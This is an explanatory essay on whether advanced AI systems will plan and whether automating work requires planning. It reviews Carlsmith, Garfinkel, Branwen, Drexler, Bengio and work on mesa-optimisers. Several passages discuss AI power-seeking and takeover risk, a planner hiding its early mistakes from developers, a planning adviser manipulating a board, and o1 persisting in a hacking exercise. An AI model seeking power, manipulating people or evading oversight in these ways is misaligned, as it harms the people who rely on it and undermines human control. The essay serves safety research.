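# Will advanced AI systems plan, and does automation need them to?

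## What planning is and where in an AI system it can take place

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by first working out what they would lead to. A chess program does this when it examines possible replies before it moves, and a person does it when comparing trains before a trip. For decades engineers wrote planning procedures by hand, so anyone could check whether a program planned by reading its code. The most capable systems now are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of numbers that a training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the procedure that such a network follows, and it is hard to work out from the numbers.

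The remaining questions are whether capable AI systems are likely to plan, including when nobody designed them to, and how much planning adds to a system that people want for automating work. The answers matter to safety researchers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the argument that AI systems might seek power over people. That argument is mainly about systems that plan, because power helps a planner reach almost any objective.

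### Three requirements

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward. Researchers in the field have usually reserved the word "planning" for systems that consult an explicit world model. A world model is whatever lets a system predict how its surroundings will change if it acts in a given way, and it is explicit if programmers built it in for that purpose. In model-free training, the designers supply neither a world model nor a planning procedure, so under the usual definition such training could never produce a planner, whatever went on inside the network.

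Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to find out whether model-free training had produced a planner, so they dropped the requirement for an explicit world model from their definition of planning. They define a system as planning if it forms possible courses of action, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence how it acts. How it makes the predictions does not matter. They note that classical AI and neuroscience use the word "planning" in much the same way.

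A system that picks an action from features of the present situation, without forming alternatives, is using a heuristic, or rule of thumb. Evaluation matters because a system can have a plan that it never compared with alternatives. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and uses "search" for generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. A memorised chess opening is a plan by this definition, but playing it requires no search.

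The requirement that the system act on the result is easy to overlook. Software agents built on language models often announce a plan before they start a task, but the plan may not affect what they do next. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tests this difference experimentally. In one condition, the model writes a plan and then proceeds, but nothing enforces the plan. In another, the structure of the declared plan determines how the program runs the task. An observer can assume that the plan influences the agent's actions only when it is enforced in this way.

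### Carlsmith's broader standard

Carlsmith defines "agentic planning" as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His main example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller uses a model of which actions cause which outcomes to select actions whose outcomes rate well by some criteria. People dispute whether even human brains literally work like this, so Carlsmith requires only that a system be "close enough" to the description for it to predict the system's behaviour. He does not require a particular algorithm or assume that an observer could easily tell whether a system qualifies.

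The standard still excludes a thermostat, which keeps a room near a set temperature by switching on the heating when a reading drops, but has no model of what the heating will do. It excludes forest fires and balls rolling downhill for the same reason. Less obviously, it also excludes a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, because the model did not select that text in order to bring anything about. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguished being capable of planning from having one's behaviour driven by it, and added that people, too, often act without using their ability to plan.

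AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, meets this standard. So does its successor MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. In 2021, Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, and about GPT-3, an early large language model. AlphaStar carried out flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but this didn't show whether it internally represented the long-term consequences of its moves. By 2025, he thought that existing AI agents met the standard, at least in a weak form.

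### A courier with five stops

An invented example shows how planning differs from its substitutes. A courier starts from a depot on a straight road with five parcels to deliver. Stop A is 1 km east of the depot, B is 2 km west, C is 5 km east, D is 10 km west and E is 21 km east. The day ends at the last delivery.

Suppose the courier always drives to the nearest remaining stop. The order is then A, B, C, D, E, with legs of 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 km, and the courier passes the depot four times and covers 57 km. This rule is a heuristic: the courier uses one feature of the present situation, the distance to the next stop, without predicting where that choice will leave them afterwards.

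A courier who plans uses a map to compare the possible orders of the five stops. With five choices for the first stop, four for the second and so on, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The courier calculates the length of each and drives the shortest, which is B, D, A, C, E. Its legs are 2, 8, 11, 4 and 16 km, or 41 km in all. The orders are the possible courses of action, the map is the world model, and the calculated lengths are the predicted consequences.

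Comparing every possible route soon becomes impractical as stops are added. Ten stops can be visited in 3,628,800 orders, and twenty in more than two quintillion. In *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the travelling salesman problem, in which the route returns to its start. The 1,107 people in their experiment did far better than the nearest-stop rule, which the paper calls "myopic", would suggest. With 24 points and a limit of 48 seconds, their routes averaged only 11% longer than the best possible. A good route therefore doesn't show that someone compared all the routes.

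A system can also get the planner's answer without planning on the day. Suppose the courier's company computes the best order for many thousands of past delivery rounds and trains a neural network to produce that order from the list of stops. The network is a policy, a rule that turns a situation into an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes a policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the probability of taking action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ of what the system has observed and done, and its task $g$. The formula has no term for alternatives or consequences. In the morning, the network receives the five addresses and immediately outputs B, D, A, C, E, without comparing the 120 possible orders.

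This is called amortisation, because the comparing was done while the company prepared the training data and every later delivery round reuses the results. Systems can do something similar for themselves. *AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) distinguishes background planning, in which a system uses a world model to improve a policy that it will reuse, from decision-time planning, in which it computes after seeing the situation it is in. The three requirements of Bush and colleagues describe only decision-time planning.

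Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, built something very like the amortised courier. They scattered points at random in a square with sides of length 1 and trained networks on a million examples of routes. For five points the average route was 2.12 long, the same to two decimals as the optimum. A network trained on 5 to 20 points still did well at 20, with 3.88 against an optimum of 3.83. At 50 points it broke down: its routes averaged 7.66, while hand-written approximate methods managed between 5.79 and 6.46. (The set-up was not wholly free of search. A procedure called beam search kept several partial routes in play, though it ranked them by the network's own probabilities and not by their length.)

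Amortisation can also work well in harder problems. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on about 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. Without any search during play, the network reached grandmaster strength in fast games against people, but it did not fully match Stockfish.

With five stops, the courier with the map and the courier with the network drive the same roads, so someone following their vans can't tell how they chose their routes. An observer could make the test harder by adding stops or closing a road, but a more widely trained network might still cope, and a planner with a bad map might not. Another test is to allow more time, which a planner can use to compare more options. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) tried this on networks that had learned Sokoban,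 a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Giving one type of network up to ten idle steps before its first move improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. This is some evidence of planning, but Bush and colleagues point out that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, so they examined the inside of such a network.

The two standards can also disagree about the amortised courier. It compares nothing while it drives, so it does not plan by the three requirements. By Carlsmith's standard, it arguably does plan when there are few stops, because "it compares the routes and takes the shortest" predicts its behaviour perfectly. With 50 stops, the same description predicts its behaviour badly. Whether a system plans under the "close enough" standard therefore depends on the range of situations considered, so it is safest to reserve "planning" for the three-part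 process and use "agentic planning" for Carlsmith's idea.

### Four places where planning can occur

The easiest case to recognise is an explicit planner, a search procedure that programmers wrote and attached to a system. AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo's approach to chess and other games, and MuZero both have one. The procedure tries out lines of play, and a neural network guides it toward the promising ones. Programmers gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, whereas MuZero learns its world model. Language models can also have explicit planners. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes systems in which the language model translates a request into a formal description and a conventional planning program solves it. The survey also reports a shift away from such systems, toward training the model itself to plan.

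Planning can also take place in written reasoning, the text a language model produces before its answer. One run of a network from input to output, called a forward pass, has a fixed number of steps, however hard the problem is. But a language model makes a new pass for every word or fragment of a word it writes, and each pass takes in the text so far. Writing therefore gives it more steps and a place to keep intermediate results. *Beyond A\** (2024) trained networks to write out the steps of a classic search algorithm before giving a solution. On unfamiliar tasks, these networks found optimal plans more often than a larger network trained only on the solutions, and they needed a tenth as many training sequences. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes many methods that explore a tree of possible lines of thought. If an outside program manages the branches,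 the system becomes harder to distinguish from one with an explicit planner.

A third possibility is latent planning, which happens in the network's internal activity and isn't written out. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define it as having an internal representation that causes the model to produce a particular later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For instance, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it, not "a". This definition is weaker than the three requirements in one respect, because it does not require the model to have compared "accountant" with anything else. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) raises the possibility that behavioural tests cannot detect such representations, in which case researchers can find them only by examining the model's internal activity.

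Finally, the planner may be a group of systems working together. In Agent S, one of the designs that *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) surveys, a manager agent produces a high-level plan and a worker agent carries out the steps. Planning can even be divided among programs that don't plan individually. For example, one program could list the courier's 120 orders, a second could return the length of any order it receives, and a third could pick the smallest number from a list. Together they would do exactly what the courier with the map did. Carlsmith's standard explicitly allows an agentic planner to consist of many interacting parts that are not planners.

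Findings about one of these places carry over poorly to the others. If a Go program plays worse without its search procedure, the drop measures what the search added to the network, but doesn't show whether the network looks ahead internally. A language model may have an internal plan without writing one, or write a long plan that has no effect on what it does. A network that cannot plan within a single forward pass may still plan over a page of text, or be part of a group that plans.

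The same complication affects the question of whether automation needs planning. If a system does its job just as well after its engineers remove the explicit planner, the job may never have needed planning, the network may have learned the planner's answers in training, or it may plan internally. The difference matters when the work changes. An amortised system, which relies on learned answers, may fail on unfamiliar jobs, as the route-finding network did at 50 points, while a system that still plans at least has a way to work out answers it didn't learn in training.

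## Why planning would help to automate work, and who disputes it

Carlsmith's case for planning begins with unfamiliar work. It is part of his larger claim that people will have strong incentives to build AI systems that combine three properties. The first is agentic planning. The second is advanced capability, which means that the systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The third is strategic awareness, which means that the world models they plan with represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

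### Work that allows few attempts

A company that wants a product to sell, a laboratory that wants to answer a question with an experiment, and an army that wants to hold a bridge all care more about the outcome than about the actions that lead to it. The setting is usually complicated and partly new, and it allows few attempts. A company can't, for example, launch a product a thousand times and keep the version that sold best. Many of the smaller jobs involved, such as gathering information, dealing with stakeholders and dividing up a budget, share these features.

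Planning suits these conditions because the failed attempts take place in the model, where they have few consequences. Carlsmith calls planning a "very powerful and general" way of getting a chosen result out of a complex and novel environment. It seems to him, "naively", that AI systems without it would be severely restricted in what they could do. The conclusion extends to systems that just answer questions. A system that forecasts events might do better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. Carlsmith gives usefulness more weight than any other reason to expect systems that plan, and says he would take substantial comfort from learning that this reason was wrong.

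The weak point in the argument is the inference that work needs planning because it allows few attempts. A company launches a given product once, but other companies have launched thousands, and a network trained on their records might have learned good rules of thumb. Carlsmith accepts that translating text, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond don't seem to need planning at current levels of performance. He also accepts that most of the work he has in mind could turn out not to need it. Highly specialised systems may also need less planning.

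Carlsmith put the argument more sharply in a reply to Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed his report. In the reply, printed in Garfinkel's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he imagines a system that arrives on a new planet and has to work out, by a deadline, how to build a car from unfamiliar materials. It has no records of similar jobs to learn from and little time for trial and error, so he finds it hard to see how it could succeed without predicting the results of its actions. The example makes it plausible that some tasks require planning, but it doesn't show how many paid jobs are like that, and most have far more precedent.

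Carlsmith is also wary of claims that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task, which he thinks have a poor record. He found it unclear whether AlphaStar and GPT-3 did high-level planning, though one might have expected StarCraft and complex programming to require it. Self-driving cars managed with a route planner like a map application's and short-term predictions of traffic, and had little understanding of the wider situation. A later example is the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, which plays without search.

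This record is a good reason to distrust any list of jobs that "obviously" need planning. It is weaker evidence against the argument from few attempts, which relies on experience being scarce rather than on how humans cope with that scarcity. The chess network had plenty of training data because an engine that searches had supplied it.

### Planners as the cheapest product

AI systems that plan could become common even if no job required planning. Carlsmith compares this to making tables from flammable wood. If that is the cheapest way to make a table, manufacturers have an incentive to do it, even though customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant tables. Developers may likewise build systems that plan because that is the cheapest way to get some other ability they want.

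Carlsmith's reason is that automating jobs one at a time requires a large set of training examples for each, which most useful jobs may lack. A system that could learn new jobs from very few examples would avoid this problem. He suggests that one way to build such a system would be to train planners in simulated environments with other agents until they had a broad understanding of how the world works, and then adapt them to particular jobs.

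Garfinkel finds this argument more convincing than the one from usefulness. He writes that a system can in principle learn any useful behaviour from experience alone, and that a version of AlphaGo without planning could match the standard one with enough experience. But in many fields no system could get enough experience, and programmers can't write a good simulation by hand for every line of work. It would often be far more efficient for AI systems to generate their own simulations and use them to decide what to do.

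Garfinkel and Carlsmith disagree less here than they seem to. Carlsmith says that planning is useful when attempts are scarce, and Garfinkel says that it reduces the number of attempts needed. They would disagree about the few employers that can tolerate unlimited failures.

As Carlsmith expected, companies now take general systems, in this case large language models, and adapt them to particular jobs. But these models got most of their broad abilities from predicting existing text, rather than from acting in simulated worlds, which was the training he described. It is therefore unclear whether they learned to plan during training.

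### Pressure on tools to act

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could be a tool. A tool calculates which action would score best and displays the result, while an agent also takes that action. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who decides. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that such tools would lose out to agents.

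Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum gain from speeding up part of a process. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times as fast. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program, speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed. A rival that removes its overseer does not have this limit.

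Overseers can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Branwen reports that from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided who won, and that the human role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

Branwen also argues that freedom to act makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses its own data can learn more from less, just as a medical trial can often stop early if researchers analyse the results as they arrive. Branwen gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always report its answer instead of acting. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act, as Branwen acknowledges. It also compares the best possible systems, which may not be the ones developers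 can afford. Language models got much of their ability from predicting text they did not choose, which is closer to Branwen's description of a tool.

Branwen's economic argument is a reason to expect that employers will stop asking people to approve each action, but not quite a reason to expect AI systems to plan. Google Maps plans, because it generates routes, predicts their travel times and compares them, but it remains a tool because someone else drives. The amortised courier network would become an agent if the company connected it to a self-driving van, even though it doesn't compare options. Branwen's argument supports expecting planning only where planning leads to better decisions, and showing that it does requires something like Carlsmith's argument.

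### Planning as a bounded service

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, denied that powerful AI has to take the form of general-purpose agents. He pictured it as a growing range of services, such as translating, driving or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every ability, and AI systems that specialise in developing services can supply new ones when customers want them. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Drexler argued that a general-purpose agent that improves itself would offer "no compelling value" beyond these services, because customers care about the service and not the kind of system that provides it.

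Drexler's services include planning, and his main example is engineering design. A conversational program finds out what the customer wants, and another program turns the description into technical specifications. The core of the service then generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the objectives and constraints, and repeats. This is planning by the three-part definition, so Drexler does not dispute that planning is useful. He claims that a planner can work with a goal that ends with the job, within fixed limits of time, money and materials.

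A planning service might still manipulate its customers. To avoid giving it a reason to, Drexler suggested scoring each plan by what it would achieve if adopted. In an invented example, plan X would earn a company $10 million, but the board has only a 30% chance of accepting it. Plan Y would earn $6 million and has an 80% chance. An adviser trained to produce results does better by recommending Y, which has an expected value of $4.8 million against $3 million for X. It does better still by describing X in whatever way gets the board to agree. Under Drexler's scoring, X rates higher and persuasion adds nothing. Drexler warned that competition could undermine this approach, because developers may win customers by selling the most appealing advice.

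He also expected people to keep making the large decisions. AI systems will take control in areas like missile defence or high-speed trading, where a delay can mean losing. But strategy is slower, and a system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer a person several excellent options. Leaders can also approve fast responses in advance, as they do in US nuclear strategy.

Drexler and Branwen disagree directly here. By Amdahl's law, the time saved by removing people from a decision depends on how much of the total time that decision takes. If developing a product takes 51 weeks and the board spends one week choosing the plan, removing the board saves less than 2% of the time. If AI cuts development to one week, the board's week is half of the total. Drexler's argument therefore holds for work that stays slow for other reasons, such as construction or clinical trials, but it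 weakens as everything else speeds up. Carlsmith also expected people to slow work down more as AI systems got faster.

After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Drexler accepted that language models had made general-purpose agents easier to build than he had thought, because one system turned out to have a very wide range of abilities. By January 2026 he still thought that events had largely matched his view. His essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes an arrangement in which competing models propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, and monitoring leads to revisions. He observes that systems made of many components have become dominant, and that "agentic" products organise work on a task rather than pursue goals of their own. This is some evidence that planners can be useful without open-ended goals, but it is not evidence against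 planning. An agent that works for a day on a programming task with a fixed budget is a bounded service, and it may plan throughout.

### A chief executive's job divided among four systems

Planning still happens when the work is divided into services, as Carlsmith shows with the job of a chief executive. He imagines a company automating its long-term strategy with several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first would rate highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into smaller tasks for other systems.

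Suppose the generator at a bicycle company produces three plans: fix prices with a rival, open a factory, or rent out bicycles by subscription. The earnings predictor returns $60 million, $40 million and $25 million. The third system gives the price-fixing plan a 1% chance of approval and the others more than 90%. A simple rule picks the highest earner that passes, which is the factory, and the fourth system turns it into tasks such as finding a site and borrowing the money. The combined system chooses actions by comparing their predicted consequences, even though no single component is trying to raise earnings by legal means. Carlsmith stresses that this planning doesn't arise by accident, since the company put the systems together to produce it.

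The division lets people intervene. The company could ask a real panel of judges, or let an executive make the final choice. Carlsmith thinks this could be a useful check, though a person who approves every proposal changes little. The checks also stop only what they test for. If lobbying to weaken a safety regulator would raise earnings, and the panel would call it legal and ethical, the combined system could choose it even though no component has a goal involving regulators.

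Garfinkel applies the idea to a whole company, suggesting that a fully automated corporation might plan even if none of its AI systems had substantial planning abilities. He points out that large networks already do much of this kind of work, such as developing the International Space Station, which involved thousands of people and many pieces of software. If AI systems divide such work in the same way, problems may come from how people connected the systems rather than how they trained any one of them. Methods for interpreting a single neural network would then help less, knowledge of how institutions work would help more, and keeping people involved would be a more promising safeguard. Garfinkel is more optimistic about a world like this.

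Carlsmith agreed with much of it. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour as if it were a very big human would often be wrong. He doubted, though, that dividing a system into components would make the whole easy to understand. If programmers have to train the components because they can't write them by hand, much of the useful thinking will probably happen inside them.

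### A predictor that does not choose

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build a powerful predictor without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would generate theories to explain observed data and use them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. It would have no lasting goals or long-term plans, and could only compute those probabilities.

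A textbook formula for a planner's choice shows what the proposal leaves out:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,V(o)$$

Here $a$ is a possible action, $o$ is a possible outcome, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of that outcome if the system takes the action, and $V(o)$ is how highly the outcome rates. For each action, the planner multiplies each outcome's probability by its rating and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest total, $a^*$. The Scientist AI would supply $P$, but it would have no $V$ of its own and would not select an action.

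LawZero, the non-profit developing the Scientist AI, warns in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that systems trained to imitate people and to optimise for outcomes can become goal-directed without their designers intending it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a team led by Bengio argues formally that a predictor can avoid this.

Part of the solution is how developers present the training data. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe. The data record that the company said so on a certain date, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the statement is true. This is meant to let the predictor learn from what people write without imitating their biases and drives. Developers also design the training so that it doesn't reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions, which removes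 a reason to manipulate anyone.

Bengio's team does not claim that the predictor could automate work alone. The 2026 paper says its guarantees do not stop people from using the predictor in an agentic system, and *AI Safety* describes one such use. A separate agent might propose to install a software patch, and the predictor would estimate the consequences. If the agent's permission to proceed depends on that estimate, the combined system compares at least two options, installing the patch and leaving the software alone, so it plans, much as the chief executive's four systems do. Bengio's proposal is a way to make one part of a planner trustworthy and is compatible with the view that automation needs planning. Its critics doubt it will be ready in time to matter, because the leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

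### Garfinkel and Carlsmith on what planning is

Garfinkel asked why planning should matter for risk, and the answer depended on what he and Carlsmith meant by "planning". Garfinkel says a policy can improve through real or simulated experience, and he calls it planning when the simulation is internal to the system. In his sense, AlphaGo plans because it simulates lines of play before it moves, whereas Dactyl, a robotic hand that practised with a Rubik's cube in an external simulator, learns.

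On this view, planning does not lead to any special kind of behaviour. A chess program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen without planning. Garfinkel thinks planning could add danger mainly by hiding a system's early mistakes. A system that learned to harm people by trial and error would fail clumsily at first, and somebody would notice. He imagines a Bond villain who had to learn to take over the world the way people learn to ride a bike. A planner can make its early mistakes inside a simulation that its developers may be unable to interpret.

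Carlsmith replied that Garfinkel was describing how a policy comes about, whereas his own concern was what the policy does. A system might learn to plan through real trial and error, then use planning to do something its training never rewarded. This is why he thinks planning matters for risk. A system that models the effects of its actions can work out that more power would serve its objectives, even if no earlier system had sought power.

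In a later discussion, Garfinkel compared AlphaGo with and without Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations of the game. With the search, the program uses these simulations to make better decisions, which improve further with more time. Without it, the network produces whatever move its training has built in. Such a network could play as well as people if developers trained it well enough, though search made AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, much stronger. Garfinkel could see no sense in which the network alone was planning, and he did not understand the purpose of a definition that counted both versions as planners.

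He conceded that a single forward pass could do something like a search, loosely defined, but only in a network with a huge number of layers, because a search takes many steps in sequence. Carlsmith agreed that shallow networks could not do much of this in practice.

Carlsmith proposed a test to separate the two ideas. A system is given a problem, runs its simulations and answers, and is then given the same problem again. Garfinkel's kind of planner should be able to do better the second time because of the simulations it ran the first time, while Carlsmith's kind need only have used them to reach its answer. But the test does not fit Garfinkel's example, AlphaGo. Its network stays fixed during play, so if it were given the same position afresh, it would just search again. Garfinkel's remark about time to think fits AlphaGo better, because it says that a planner can improve its decision without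 any further learning.

That criterion is also more practical for an employer, who can check whether extra time improves the work without examining the network. As with the Sokoban networks, though, such an improvement does not prove planning. By the three-part definition, AlphaGo with tree search plans, but the network alone plans only if it compares options internally.

Carlsmith granted that a system is more dangerous if its simulations can change its policy, since its behaviour may then shift without new data from the world. He still thought a system without this ability was dangerous enough, and that many tasks would call for one.

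### How likely experts thought the incentives were

Carlsmith gave an 80% probability that there will be strong incentives to build systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, assuming they become possible and affordable by 2070. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, asked reviewers for a rough probability of the same claim. The eleven who gave one ranged from 20% to 90%, with a median of 80%. Three chose 50%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest figure and wanted a clearer account of agentic planning.

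Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, answered a very similar survey for the company Good Judgment, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Their combined estimate in May 2023 was 90%. But they gave a 1% probability to Carlsmith's whole argument, which ends in an existential catastrophe, compared with the 5% in his original report.

These figures don't measure how much automation depends on planning. Someone who was sure that companies would want planners, but doubted that the planners would need strategic awareness, would have given a low number. The questionnaire also used "incentives" in the same sense as the flammable tables example, so a high number could mean only that planners would be the cheapest systems to build. Garfinkel gave 80%, the same as Carlsmith, but denied that systems that can plan are inherently more useful. The reviewers were people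 Open Philanthropy had approached, not a sample of the field. Everyone answered before AI agents could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day.

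## Why planning might arise without anyone intending it

Developers may end up with systems that plan even if no customer asked for planning. This is Carlsmith's third reason to expect planning in advanced AI, after its usefulness and the chance that planners will be the cheapest systems to build. If planning improves a network's results, training may produce it, even on a task that doesn't look like planning, such as predicting text. The designers might not expect this and might not be able to tell that it had happened. Carlsmith adds that several systems could together behave like a planner even if nobody connected them for that purpose.

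He gives this reason less weight than usefulness, and the two tend to apply to the same jobs. Training keeps what raises the score, so unintended planning should appear mainly where planning helps with the work. If rules of thumb did most jobs as well as planning does, employers would have little reason to want planners, and training would seldom produce them. But a network might learn to plan because planning helped during training, then be given a job that doesn't need it.

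### Predicting people who plan

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), defends the text-prediction example. It describes an imagined transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor gives a novel answer. A network that can predict the answer the first time it appears must be able to do the physics. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a network would probably need internal parts that steer its attention toward whatever matters most for the prediction.

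*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) suggests a more direct route to planning. People often act by comparing options, so a network may have to reproduce that process to predict what they do. It could then use the same process to make its own choices.

The training task doesn't determine what happens inside a network. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's language model, predicting where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model represents features of the problem as spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates them. This method would be hard to guess from the task, although it isn't an example of planning.

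Reproducing a planner's reasoning is also different from planning. When a network learns to predict existing text, its predictions don't change the words that follow, so it can't raise its score by choosing words for their effects. Such training may reward working out where a writer is heading, which is closer to Hanna and Ameisen's latent planning than to Carlsmith's agentic planning. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a good way to make predictions come true is often to steer the world toward them, but a network learning from a fixed collection of text can't do this. They also call the question moot, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to complete tasks as well as to predict text.

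### Search that nobody programmed

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. The training process is an optimiser, because it searches through possible values for the network's parameters. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call that network a "mesa-optimiser".

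A system can produce good results without being an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but only because a person searched for a design that would. Similarly, a network that performs well may be a collection of rules of thumb that training selected.

A mesa-optimiser doesn't have to plan. It might, for instance, search through possible readings of an ambiguous sentence without predicting what any action would lead to. A network that had learned to search through courses of action and compare their predicted results would be both a mesa-optimiser and a planner. The definition of a mesa-optimiser requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, which Carlsmith's definition does not.

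Safety researchers worry about this case because nobody chooses a mesa-optimiser's objective directly. Suppose developers reward a system for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. The system might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, a system that had learned to look for red things would plan competently to reach the furniture.

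### When training should favour search

The paper's main argument starts from the amount of narrowing that a good choice requires. Picking one of the courier's 120 possible orders means halving the set of candidates about seven times. Training can do this narrowing in advance by building good rules into the network, or the network can do some of it when it acts. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to ask which is better:

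$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

$P$ is the total narrowing that training can do, $N$ is the number of different situations the system will face, and $x$ is the narrowing that the network does for itself in each one. Training uses $f(x)$ of $P$ to build a network capable of that much search, and the rest goes into stored rules. Under the model's assumption that each situation needs entirely different rules, that remainder is divided by $N$. The network can apply all of its search to whichever situation it faces, so $x$ is not divided.

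Some invented numbers show the effect. Let the budget be 10,000 units, and let $x$ units of search cost $x^2$ to build.

| Different situations | Best amount of search | Contribution of stored rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

Search is barely worth having for ten situations, but for a thousand, the best use of the whole budget is to build a network that searches.

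Chess and Go have enormous numbers of positions, and one general strategy, a search guided by rules of thumb, works well across all of them. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without a built-in planner would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well, given reasonable limits on computation. Ruoss and colleagues later trained a chess network that plays well without a built-in planner. This result is consistent with the prediction, since the network could be searching internally, and researchers have since found signs of planning inside some game-playing networks.

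Training tends to favour simple solutions, which should also make search more likely, because a short search procedure can produce very complicated behaviour. For a long enough maze, a list of every turn is longer than a general method for solving mazes. Training with a strong enough bias towards short solutions might therefore produce the general method even if it used only one maze.

Search also requires computation at the time of action. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be more likely in networks that can save intermediate results, such as recurrent networks, which pass information from one time step to the next. Saving results gives these networks longer to finish a calculation. Language models can now do something similar by writing out their reasoning.

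Other features of training make learned search less likely. Developers may penalise slow answers, which favours working things out in advance. They may restrict a system to a narrow range of tasks, as Drexler's services would, or attach an explicit planner. Either measure leaves the network less to gain by searching. Training may also fail to find a search procedure that would work well, because it usually proceeds by small changes that must each improve the score, and a search procedure with half its components missing may not improve it.

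### Training for success on hard tasks

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for success will tend to produce systems that pursue goals. In the chapter summarised in *Resources for Chapter 3*, they claim that an AI able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to "want" things. They mean that it will reliably steer toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like human feelings.

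*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* suggests that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without much initiative if the cure turns out to be a simple drug, but that curing ageing seems to require a system that decides what it needs to know, runs its own experiments and persists after failures. The paper argues that companies will keep training AI systems on harder problems, which will select for these habits. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which showed such persistence in a computer security exercise although its developers had trained it to solve puzzles in general and not to hack.

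Part of this argument is nearly true by definition, since a system that completes long tasks despite obstacles must, in some sense, steer around them. But even a thermostat shows a very simple form of "wanting" on this account, and it doesn't plan. *The Road to Wanting* gives the further argument needed to get from persistence to planning. A driver who memorises "sharp left at the gas station" knows one journey, whereas a driver who learns the street map can work out new ones. Selection for success over a wide range of obstacles should therefore favour a world model combined with a search for plans.

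They also answer the worry that training can't reach a search procedure by small steps. If planning brought no benefit until it reached the human level, they argue, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's, which use less energy. They conclude that a little planning must already have been useful enough to justify the extra energy. The inference is plausible, but a mouse's larger brain has other uses, such as processing smells and remembering places.

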